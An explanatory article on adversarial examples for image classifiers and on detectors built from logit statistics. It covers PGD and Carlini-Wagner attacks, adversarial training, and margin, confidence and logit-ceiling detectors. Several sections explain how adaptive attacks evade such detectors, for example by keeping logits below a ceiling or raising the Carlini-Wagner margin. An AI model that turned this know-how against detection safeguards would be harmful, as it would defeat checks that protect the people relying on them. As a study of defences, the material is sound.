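# Detecting adversarial examples from logit statistics, and how detection relates to robust classification

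## Adversarial examples, logits and detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Usually this is a photograph that a neural network labels correctly until an attacker adjusts the pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) described the effect in deep image classifiers, and researchers developed two kinds of defence in response. Robust classification aims to classify altered inputs correctly, while detection aims only to spot them and refuse to answer. Many detectors use the classifier's logits, which are its raw class scores, on the theory that altering an image leaves some trace in them.

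Neither line of work has solved the problem. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision, more than a decade after the discovery of adversarial examples.

### From image to logits to probabilities

An image classifier is a function from one list of numbers to another. The field's main test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input list has 3,072 entries. The output list has ten entries, called logits, one for each class (airplane, truck, cat and so on). The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. Logits can be negative, and they need not add up to any fixed total.

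To turn logits into probabilities, classifiers apply a function called softmax. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. Take three classes with logits 5, 3 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of about 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. Now add 10 to every logit. The probabilities stay exactly the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The overall level of the scores disappears at this step, so a detector that reads logits has somewhat more to work with than one that reads probabilities.

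Softmax also compresses large differences between logits, so a lead of 20 and a lead of 30 both give a probability of almost 1. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) moved in a straight line from natural images to their adversarial versions and found that the logit of the attacker's chosen class rose almost linearly. The probability of that class hardly changes at first and then rises sharply. An attack that follows the probability therefore gets almost no guidance at the start, which is one reason they based their own attack on logits.

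### Measuring a small change

Researchers define "slightly" with a norm, which measures the size of the change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in that norm. Most papers use one of two norms.

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in the image at once, each by at most 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the full range. For example, a red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

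The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, that allows a shift of only about 2.3/255 each, but the attacker could also use the whole budget to move one colour value by half its range. An L∞ attack that moves every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 size of about 1.74. A budget can therefore be interpreted only if the norm is known, and results under one norm do not carry over to the other.

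*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation, based on a weighted sum, of why a change of 3% per pixel can be enough. If a score is the sum of *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size *m*, an attacker can raise it by ε × *m* × *n* by moving every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With ε = 8/255, 3,072 inputs and weights of size 0.1, the score rises by about 9.6, which is very large compared with the logits above. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.17, because most of it cancels out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way, and the attack they derived from this argument worked.

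Norms only roughly measure how people perceive changes to an image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that humans also misclassify much of the adversarial data that fools its best CIFAR-10 model, so some perturbations within the norm budget evidently change what people see in the image.

### Two kinds of attack

Nearly all attacks use the gradient, which measures how fast some quantity changes as each input value changes. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the image. The two standard families of attack differ in what they optimise.

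Projected gradient descent, or PGD, tries to do as much damage as the budget allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. The attacker picks a loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In the three-class example the loss is 0.13 if the first class is correct; an attack that pushes its probability down to 1% raises the loss to 4.6. Starting from a random point within the budget, PGD repeats

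$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss, α is the step size and Π pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. Nothing in this procedure stops it once the label has flipped. It goes on raising the loss until the steps run out, and often the wrong class finishes far ahead. Even the one-step forerunner of PGD has this effect: on handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got a network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%.

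The Carlini-Wagner attack has the opposite priority. It looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\, -\kappa\right)$$

where $t$ is the class the attacker wants, $x'$ the altered image and $c$ a constant that the attacker tunes by repeated search. The first term is the size of the change. The second compares the target's logit with the best of the others, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ. With κ = 0 the search has no reason to go on after the target class draws level, so the resulting image sits just past the boundary between two classes, with its top two logits nearly tied. The difference between those two logits is the logit margin. Raising κ forces the target class into a clear lead, at the price of a larger change.

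A PGD example and a Carlini-Wagner example made from the same photograph can have quite different logits, with the first showing a confident wrong answer and the second a near tie. A detector that catches one kind may miss the other, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and its settings.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has lasted best is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did so with one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a min-max problem:

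$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $S$ for the set of changes within the budget. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, replaces the originals with the altered images while keeping the correct labels, and updates the weights. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, both on the 0-to-255 scale.

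Robustness depended heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. Networks trained on one-step examples at large perturbation budgets learned to handle those examples but had no robustness to PGD. The CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so evaluators run strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs a fixed ensemble of four attacks named AutoAttack and also records the best known attack against each model. For CIFAR-10 with a budget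 of 8/255, it lists an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy, and the leading entry has 73.71%. Another network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under a more careful attack.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, so users lose accuracy even when there is no attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models with conventionally trained networks of the same or a closely related design. The robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average.

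### Why detection looked easier

Given these numbers, detecting adversarial inputs is an appealing alternative to classifying them correctly. If an attacker has altered an image of an airplane so that the network labels it a truck, a robust classifier must still label it "airplane", whereas a detector only has to flag the image as altered. A detector can also be added to an existing classifier without retraining it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write that researchers turned to detection because attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, cites several papers that consider detection the easier task. Much of the hope for detection rested on the assumption that adversarial images differ intrinsically from natural ones, and that a good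 enough statistic would pick up the difference.

A detector is a classifier that can reject an input instead of assigning it a class. Most detectors compute a single score for each input and reject the input when the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of natural inputs that it rejects. Neither rate is useful alone, because a detector that rejects every input has a true positive rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%.

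Suppose the score is one minus the highest softmax probability, so that hesitant predictions score high. Of 20 natural images, 16 score below 0.25, three fall between 0.25 and 0.40, and one scores 0.55. Ten adversarial images score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85. Three thresholds give three different detectors:

| Flag scores above | Natural images flagged | Adversarial images flagged |
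|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0 of 20 (0%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 0.40 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

No threshold catches the three adversarial images at the bottom of the range without also flagging many natural ones. Those are the confident mistakes.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen natural one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

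The AUROC can make a detector look better than it is in practice, because it averages over all false positive rates, including ones too high for practical use. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) set their threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of clean images, which fixes the false positive rate near 5%. Against PGD attacks aimed at the detector, their CIFAR-10 detector had an AUROC of 0.79, but its true positive rate was 39% at a false positive rate of 5%, and 22% at 1%.

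Even a 5% false positive rate is high when attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, then among 100,000 inputs a detector with the middle threshold in the table would flag 60 of the 100 adversarial inputs and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All these rates depend on what the attacker knows. In a fixed attack, the attacker targets the classifier alone and takes no account of the detector. An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence it faces, including the detector's weights and threshold. (There are cases in between. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that a change made for one network often fools another, so an attacker can practise on a home-made copy.)

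One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested was a second neural network trained to distinguish natural images from adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, it identified fixed attacks with 98% accuracy, but an adaptive attack succeeded every time. For the adaptive attack, they combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with eleven outputs, one for each digit and one for "adversarial", which was the largest exactly when the detector flagged the image. They then ran their ordinary attack on this function, targeting one of the ten digits. The changes to the images were only about 10% larger than those needed without the detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector performed poorly even against fixed attacks, flagging 40% of natural images in order to catch 70% of adversarial ones.

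*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defences came with an adaptive evaluation in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The paper also presents attacks that circumvent all thirteen of the recent defences it examines, most of which had already been through such an evaluation. Those earlier evaluations had often reused an adaptive attack that broke a previous defence without adapting it to the new one.

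## The logit margin and what it measures

The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest, so an image with logits 5, 3 and 0 has a margin of 2. The margin is zero when the top two classes tie, and the predicted class can change only by passing through such a tie. Papers with labelled data often use a signed version, the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the others, which is positive exactly when the classifier is right. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) defines the decision boundary of a class as the set of inputs where this signed margin is zero. A detector in use has no labels, so it must use the unsigned version, which can't distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer.

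The difference between the logits of two named classes is their log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = z_i - z_j$$

The softmax denominators cancel, so the ratio of the top two classes' probabilities depends only on the margin between their logits. With a margin of 2, the top class is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the runner-up.

Most detectors assume that a small margin means the input lies close to a boundary between two classes. This is nearly exact when distance is measured in the network's last layer, but it can be badly wrong when distance is measured in pixels.

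### Distance in the last layer

The last layer of a standard classifier is linear. The earlier layers together turn the image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, its features, and the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of them:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant. Classes $i$ and $j$ tie where $z_i = z_j$. Both logits are linear in the features, so the points where they are equal form a flat surface.

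Suppose class $i$ leads class $j$. A step η in feature space changes the lead by $(w_i - w_j)\cdot\eta$, and the step reaches the surface once it has used up the whole lead. In the L2 norm the quickest route runs straight against $w_i - w_j$, and each unit of distance along it removes the length of $w_i - w_j$ from the lead. The distance to the boundary is therefore

$$d_{ij} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|_*}$$

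The star marks the dual norm, which measures how much a weighted sum can change per unit of step size. L2 is its own dual. The dual of L∞ is L1, the sum of the absolute values, because an L∞ step can move every coordinate by the full amount at once.

In a classifier with two classes, two input numbers and no hidden layers, the features are the input itself. If the weight difference is (3, 4) and the margin is 2, the L2 distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the L2 length of (3, 4), or 2/5 = 0.4. The shortest route is to lower the first number by 0.24 and the second by 0.32, which reduces the margin by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2. In L∞ the divisor is 3 + 4 = 7, so the boundary is 2/7, or about 0.29, away. An attacker reaches it by lowering both numbers by 2/7.

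Multiplying every weight and constant by 10 makes all the logits ten times as large, so the margin rises from 2 to 20. The weight difference becomes (30, 40), with length 50, so the boundary is still 20/50 = 0.4 away. Every input keeps its label, but softmax confidence rises from 88% to 99.9999998%. Raw margins are therefore not comparable between networks, and a threshold that suits one may be useless for another.

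Distances in feature space have no fixed unit either. Doubling all the features and halving the last layer's weights leaves the logits unchanged but doubles every distance in feature space. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) normalises its distances because of this kind of rescaling.

With three or more classes, the runner-up also need not be the class with the nearest boundary. Suppose class A leads B by 2, with a weight difference of length 5, and leads C by 3, with a weight difference of length 15. The boundary with B is 0.4 away and the boundary with C is 0.2 away, but the logit margin is 2, the lead over B. The margin is proportional to the distance to the nearest boundary only if all the class weight vectors are equally far apart, which makes the divisor the same for every pair.

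In practice this condition seems to matter little. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested how well the logit margin and the exact feature-space distance each ranked test images by input margin, the size of the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. Across 26 adversarially trained networks, replacing the logit margin with the exact distance changed the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, by at most 0.04.

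### From features back to pixels

An attacker changes pixels and has no direct access to features, so the input margin is what decides whether an attack can succeed. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, describe it as the length of the "shortest successful perturbation". Computing it exactly is intractable for deep networks. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, because the nearest boundary cannot be further away than the one the attack crossed. (Readers of this literature need some care here: *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) complains that authors use "margin" for differences between outputs, distances in input space and distances in hidden layers alike.)

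The logit margin can supply a lower bound, provided that one knows how steep the network is. Suppose that no difference between two logits can change by more than $L$ for each unit that the input moves. This limit $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. If an image starts with margin $m$, then after a change of size $d$ the leading class is still ahead of every other class by at least $m - Ld$. That is positive as long as $d$ is below $m/L$, so

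$$\text{input margin} \ge \frac{m}{L}$$

Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, proves a local version, in which $L$ has to hold only in a neighbourhood of the image. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, give each pair of classes its own constant and take the smallest ratio. If the constant instead limits how far the whole logit vector can move in L2, the divisor becomes $\sqrt{2}L$, as in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), because a move of length 1 can raise one logit by 0.71 and lower another by 0.71, changing their difference by 1.41.

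$L$ can be very large. The stretch factors of successive layers multiply, so twenty layers that each stretch distances by at most 1.5 could together stretch them by a factor of about 3,300. This worst-case product is usually far too pessimistic, but ordinary networks are still steep. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) maps the margin of a ResNet-56, a standard image network, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07, roughly a seventh of the common budget of 0.5.

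Brau and colleagues compare the ResNet with a network whose design limits its Lipschitz constant to 1. That network has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 around the image, which by the formula with $\sqrt{2}$ corresponds to a logit margin of only about 0.34. Although its margin is thirty times smaller than the ResNet's, its prediction withstands changes more than three times as large. They conclude that a large margin is evidence of robustness only if the Lipschitz constant is known and small.

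Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Cross-entropy loss falls whenever the correct logit's lead over the others grows, and multiplying all the logits by 10 increases that lead for every correctly classified image without moving a boundary. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that training can also raise the logit margin while leaving the input margin small if the logits change rapidly near the boundary.

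Steepness differs between images as well as between networks, so ranking images by margin can put them in the wrong order of distance from the boundary. Suppose one image has a margin of 8 that shrinks by 100 per unit of distance, and another has a margin of 2 that shrinks by 5 per unit. The boundary is 0.08 away from the first image and 0.4 away from the second, but a detector based on the margin would rate the second as more fragile.

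Ngnawé and colleagues note that capping $L$ does not guarantee that logit margins rank images by their distance from the boundary. With $L = 1$, the margin cannot exceed the distance, but it can be much smaller. An image at distance 1 can have a margin of 0.9 while an image at distance 3 has a margin of 0.5. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if it ranks images in the same order by margin and by distance, and many adversarially trained networks come close to this.

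### Confidence, the largest logit and LogitGap

Detectors also use two other numbers from the same list: softmax confidence, which is the highest probability, and the largest logit by itself. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the top class's term gives

$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)}}$$

Confidence depends on the top class's lead over every other class, while the margin measures only its lead over the runner-up. With ten classes and a margin of 2, confidence is 45% if the other nine classes are tied, and close to 88% if all of them except the runner-up are far behind. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the largest logit but not the margin or the confidence.

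| Logits | Largest logit | Logit margin | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.876 |
| 15, 13, 10 | 15 | 2 | 0.876 |
| 30, 10, 5 | 30 | 20 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 60, 10, 5 | 60 | 50 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² |

The bottom two rows illustrate saturation. The margins are 20 and 50, but in 32-bit arithmetic both confidences round to exactly 1, so a detector that uses probabilities cannot tell the two inputs apart.

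*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a milder real case. A CIFAR-10 classifier had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw logits, which the paper uses as a score, separated the two images much more clearly. But a wider spread of scores does not necessarily help detect attacks, because a margin of 50 on one image and 20 on another may only mean that the logits change faster around the first image.

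House numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier are an example of out-of-distribution input, meaning here an image whose true class is not among those the network knows. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a score called LogitGap to find such images. It is the average distance from the top logit to all the others:

$$\text{LogitGap} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\left(z_{(1)} - z_{(j)}\right)$$

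where $K$ is the number of classes and $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, \dots$ are the logits from highest to lowest. The name invites confusion with the logit margin, but the two can rank inputs in opposite orders. Logits of 10, 9, 0 and 0 have a margin of 1 and a LogitGap of 7, while for 10, 7, 7 and 7 both are 3.

A variant averages over only the top $N$ logits, and at $N = 2$ it equals the logit margin. In an experiment with 100 classes, Liang and colleagues found that performance fell when $N$ was too small and remained good when $N$ was between 20% and 50% of the number of classes. The logit margin is therefore probably a poor choice for their task.

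On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary test images, LogitGap wrongly accepted an average of 34.9% of out-of-distribution images across six collections. Softmax confidence wrongly accepted 37.2%, and the largest logit 48.2%.

These figures do not apply to adversarial examples. LogitGap works because unfamiliar images that no one has altered tend to produce flat logits, with no class far ahead. An adversarial photograph of a cat still shows a class the network knows, and the attacker chooses its pixels to change the logits. An attack such as PGD often puts the wrong class far ahead, which is the pattern LogitGap treats as normal. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tested 16 earlier out-of-distribution detectors, all designed to be added to already trained networks, and found that none performed adequately on adversarial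 examples.

### Tampered inputs and easily flipped inputs

"Detection" of adversarial examples can refer to two questions. The first is whether someone has tampered with an input, which depends on the input's history. The second is whether a small change to the input could change the classifier's prediction, which depends only on where the input lies relative to the decision boundaries.

Suppose the budget is 8/255 in L∞. An unaltered photograph has an input margin of 2/255, so a small change within the budget would flip its label. A second photograph has an input margin of 20/255, and an attacker alters it by 8/255 without changing the label. The altered image is still at least 12/255 from any boundary, so no further change within the budget can flip its label.

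Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, study the second question. They call an untouched image attackable if a very small change can flip its predicted class, and they tried to pick out such images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Small neural networks trained on the features of three other classifiers did this better than low softmax confidence. They conclude that a model's uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for distance to the boundary.

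The two questions also call for different test sets. To test for tampering, researchers mix natural images with attacked ones. Ngnawé and colleagues test the logit margin only on natural images, and the goal is to flag those whose predicted class an attack could change. A high AUROC in their setting therefore doesn't show that the margin detects attacked images.

The questions are still linked when an attack succeeds. If an attacker changed the label by perturbing the input by ε or less, undoing the perturbation restores the old label. Every successful adversarial example therefore has an input margin of at most ε, so a detector that rejected all inputs with input margins up to ε would catch them all.

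*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) does this for a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, where the logit margin gives a lower bound on the input margin. Its test provably rejects every successful L2 attack within the budget, but its false positive rate rises with the budget because natural images near a boundary also fail the test.

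This approach fails on an ordinary network because the logit margin of a PGD example can be large even though its input margin is at most ε. A threshold on the logit margin then accepts the example. Knowing the exact input margin would not help much. On RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, attacks within 8/255 can flip essentially every test image that the network classifies correctly. Rejecting every easily flipped input would therefore catch every successful attack on this network, but it would also reject nearly all the natural images that the network classifies correctly.

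## Detectors that read the logits of a single input

The logit detectors that need the least compute run an image through the classifier once and use its logits to decide whether to reject it. Some reject images whose largest logit is unusually high, others reject images whose top two logits are unusually close, and others learn from examples which combinations of logits are suspicious. The idea goes back to a simple statistic for detecting ordinary classification mistakes.

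### Softmax confidence as a warning sign

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, ranked inputs by the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest softmax probability. Correct predictions tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. Confidence was informative only as a ranking, because wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 still had an average confidence of 80%, and the MNIST classifier averaged 91% on random noise.

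Those experiments included no adversarial examples. The same two researchers tried the idea on attacked images in a companion paper, *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016). Besides the highest probability, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the softmax output and a uniform distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_i p_i \log(K p_i)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes this is 0 when all the classes are equally likely, 2.30 when one class has all the probability, and 1.61 when two classes share it equally. An attack that stops once the wrong class reaches about 50% leaves a low value, whereas most clean images have a high one. The paper calls such examples easy to detect but gives no detection rate.

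Hendrycks and Gimpel also attacked this detector themselves, with full knowledge of it. They gave the attack 1,000 steps to find an altered CIFAR-10 image whose divergence was close to the average for clean images.

| Allowed distance from the clean average | Attacks that succeeded | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.43 |
| 1 standard deviation | 83% | 1.38 |
| 1/2 standard deviation | 63% | 1.08 |
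| 1/4 standard deviation | 70% | 2.82 |

They concluded that evading the detector makes the altered image worse, though they also wrote that attackers could already bypass it. The table probably overstates how much worse. Any image that meets a tighter limit also meets the looser ones, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often at half a standard deviation as at a quarter. This search succeeded less often at half, so it missed solutions that existed. Using a newer attack, Vashagh and Razavi-Far got at least 97% of their adversarial examples in each of three datasets past a threshold on softmax confidence.

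Another detector in the companion paper uses the logits less directly. A decoder attached to a digit classifier rebuilds the image from the logits and a ten-number summary, and the score is the difference between the image and its reconstruction. The decoder reconstructed adversarial digits less accurately than clean ones, and the score separated the two with an AUROC of 0.96. The attack in that experiment did not take the decoder into account.

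### Logits that are too large

Because softmax saturates, an attack can keep raising the wrong class's logit long after its confidence has reached 100%. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) call the resulting examples over-optimized in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*. They altered a photograph of an arctic fox in three ways so that a ResNet-50 labelled it "radio". All three versions had 100% confidence, but their logits differed greatly. Across 1,000 attacked images, confidence reached 100% within a few steps, while the largest logit kept rising.

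Their detector sets a ceiling for each class from natural images alone:

1. Run the training images through the classifier once and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, collect the largest logit of every image.
3. Find the first quartile $Q_1$, which a quarter of these values fall below, and the third quartile $Q_3$, which three quarters fall below. The interquartile range is $\mathrm{IQR} = Q_3 - Q_1$.
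4. Set the ceiling at $T = Q_3 + k \cdot \mathrm{IQR}$, and flag a new image if the logit of its predicted class is above that class's ceiling.

If the middle half of the dog images have largest logits between 10 and 14, the interquartile range is 4, and with $k = 3$ the ceiling is $14 + 3 \times 4 = 26$. Ozbulak and colleagues chose quartiles because the distribution of logits varied widely across classes, networks and datasets. Quartiles do not assume a normal distribution, and a few extreme values barely change them. The constant $k$ comes from box plots, where 1.5 conventionally marks mild outliers and 3 marks extreme ones.

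At $k = 3$, the detector flagged at most 0.07% of natural images. Ozbulak and colleagues also used $k_{\min}$, the smallest $k$ at which the detector flags no natural image. They chose it using the training and test images together, which guarantees a false positive rate of zero on those images but gives little evidence about the rate on new ones.

To see how much room the ceiling leaves an attacker, they made 500 adversarial examples for each class, using ten randomly selected classes in the case of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacks were Carlini-Wagner and the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD. For each class they took the highest logit that any example reached, $z_{\max}$, and computed the share of the range from zero to $z_{\max}$ that lies above the ceiling:

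$$\frac{z_{\max} - T}{z_{\max}}$$

| Dataset and network | Natural images flagged at k = 3 | k_min | Share of range above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0% | 2.2 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | 0.07% | 4.9 | 68% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.03% | 4.6 | 75% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.009% | 3.9 | 79% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.07% | 4.9 | 89% |

The paper presents the last column as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, but the column doesn't measure that. Suppose the ceiling is 25, one example out of 500 reaches a logit of 100, and the other 499 stay below 25. The share is 75%, yet the detector catches only one of the 500. Running the attack for longer would raise $z_{\max}$ and therefore the share. The apparent improvement with image size also comes from a higher $z_{\max}$, because the highest logits the attacks could reach were about 7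 times as high on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, and about 200 times as high on ImageNet.

The attacks were not designed to evade the detector. Ozbulak and colleagues consider it unfair to the defender to assume that the attacker knows both the model and the defence, but they concede that such an attacker could keep the logits below the ceiling. They recommend the test only as a lightweight first filter in front of other defences.

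Even without such an attacker, adversarial examples do not always have high logits, though evidence from ImageNet does link them to higher logits. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2019) ran PGD with a budget of 16/255 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that it usually raised the mean of the 1,000 logits. The mean is a different statistic from the maximum, since raising only the top logit by 100 would raise the mean by just 0.1. PGD gains nothing from raising all the logits together, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output. The higher mean is therefore a side effect of how the network responds to the attack, and another network could respond differently.

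Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) found the opposite effect on MNIST in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*. The largest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified digits but only 10.8 for BIM examples. It averaged 8.8 for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step forerunner of PGD, and 3.4 for DeepFool, which moves an image only as far as the nearest decision boundary. They suggest that lowering the other classes' logits may be easier than raising the target's. Ozbulak and colleagues also used BIM on MNIST, but they looked for the most extreme example in each class, whereas these figures are averages, so an upper limit on the logits can catch the extreme examples and still miss typical ones.

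### A top-two gap that is too small

Attacks that minimize the change to the image have the opposite effect, leaving the top two logits nearly equal. Kwon and colleagues built a detector that flags an image when the gap between these two logits is below a threshold. In their tests, where the attacker knew the classifier but not the threshold, it caught about 99% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and about 95% on CIFAR-10.

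These rates depend on the attack's settings. With κ = 0, a detector that flags near ties is largely detecting the Carlini-Wagner attack's stopping rule, and an attacker can avoid the tie by raising κ.

How large a lead an attacker can build depends on the steepness of the network. Suppose again that no difference between two logits can change by more than $L$ per unit of distance. The image starts with margin $m$, and a change of size $d$ gives a wrong class the lead by a new margin $m'$. The original class was ahead of that wrong class by at least $m$ and is now behind it by at least $m'$, so their difference has changed by at least $m + m'$. It cannot have changed by more than $Ld$, and therefore

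$$m' \le Ld - m$$

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* proves this bound, with an extra constant that depends on the norm. The attacker must use part of the perturbation budget to remove the original margin, and only the rest can build a margin for the new class. With $L = 10$, $d = 0.5$ and $m = 3$, the new margin is at most 2. With $L = 100$, it can be as high as 47. When $L$ is large, the bound allows a successful adversarial example to have a large margin, so a detector that looks for small margins relies on the attacker stopping soon after the predicted class changes.

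### What each threshold misses

The table below applies both rules to five invented images. One rule flags an image if its largest logit is above 26, a ceiling used for every class, and the other flags it if its margin is below 1. All the attacks start from photographs of cats and aim for the label "dog".

| Image | Cat | Dog | Truck | Margin | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 13 | 6 | 1 | 7 | Neither rule |
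| Blurred photograph of a cat | 7.1 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.5 | Small margin |
| Attack that barely succeeds | 9.0 | 9.2 | 1 | 0.2 | Small margin |
| Moderately confident attack | 5 | 12 | 2 | 7 | Neither rule |
| Over-optimized attack | 8 | 41 | 3 | 33 | Large logit |

The ceiling misses the attack that barely succeeds, and the margin rule misses the over-optimized one. Using both rules catches these two attacks but misses the moderately confident one, which has the same margin as the clear photograph of the cat. An attacker could produce it without knowing either threshold, since a few steps of PGD may happen to end at that margin. Tightening the thresholds would not help much, because any margin threshold high enough to catch this attack would also flag the photograph.

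### Learning a pattern from all the logits

In *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021) argue that a threshold on the gap between the two largest logits discards useful information. They instead trained a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between two groups of points, on all ten logits of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its radial basis function kernel lets the boundary curve, so it can separate several suspicious regions at once.

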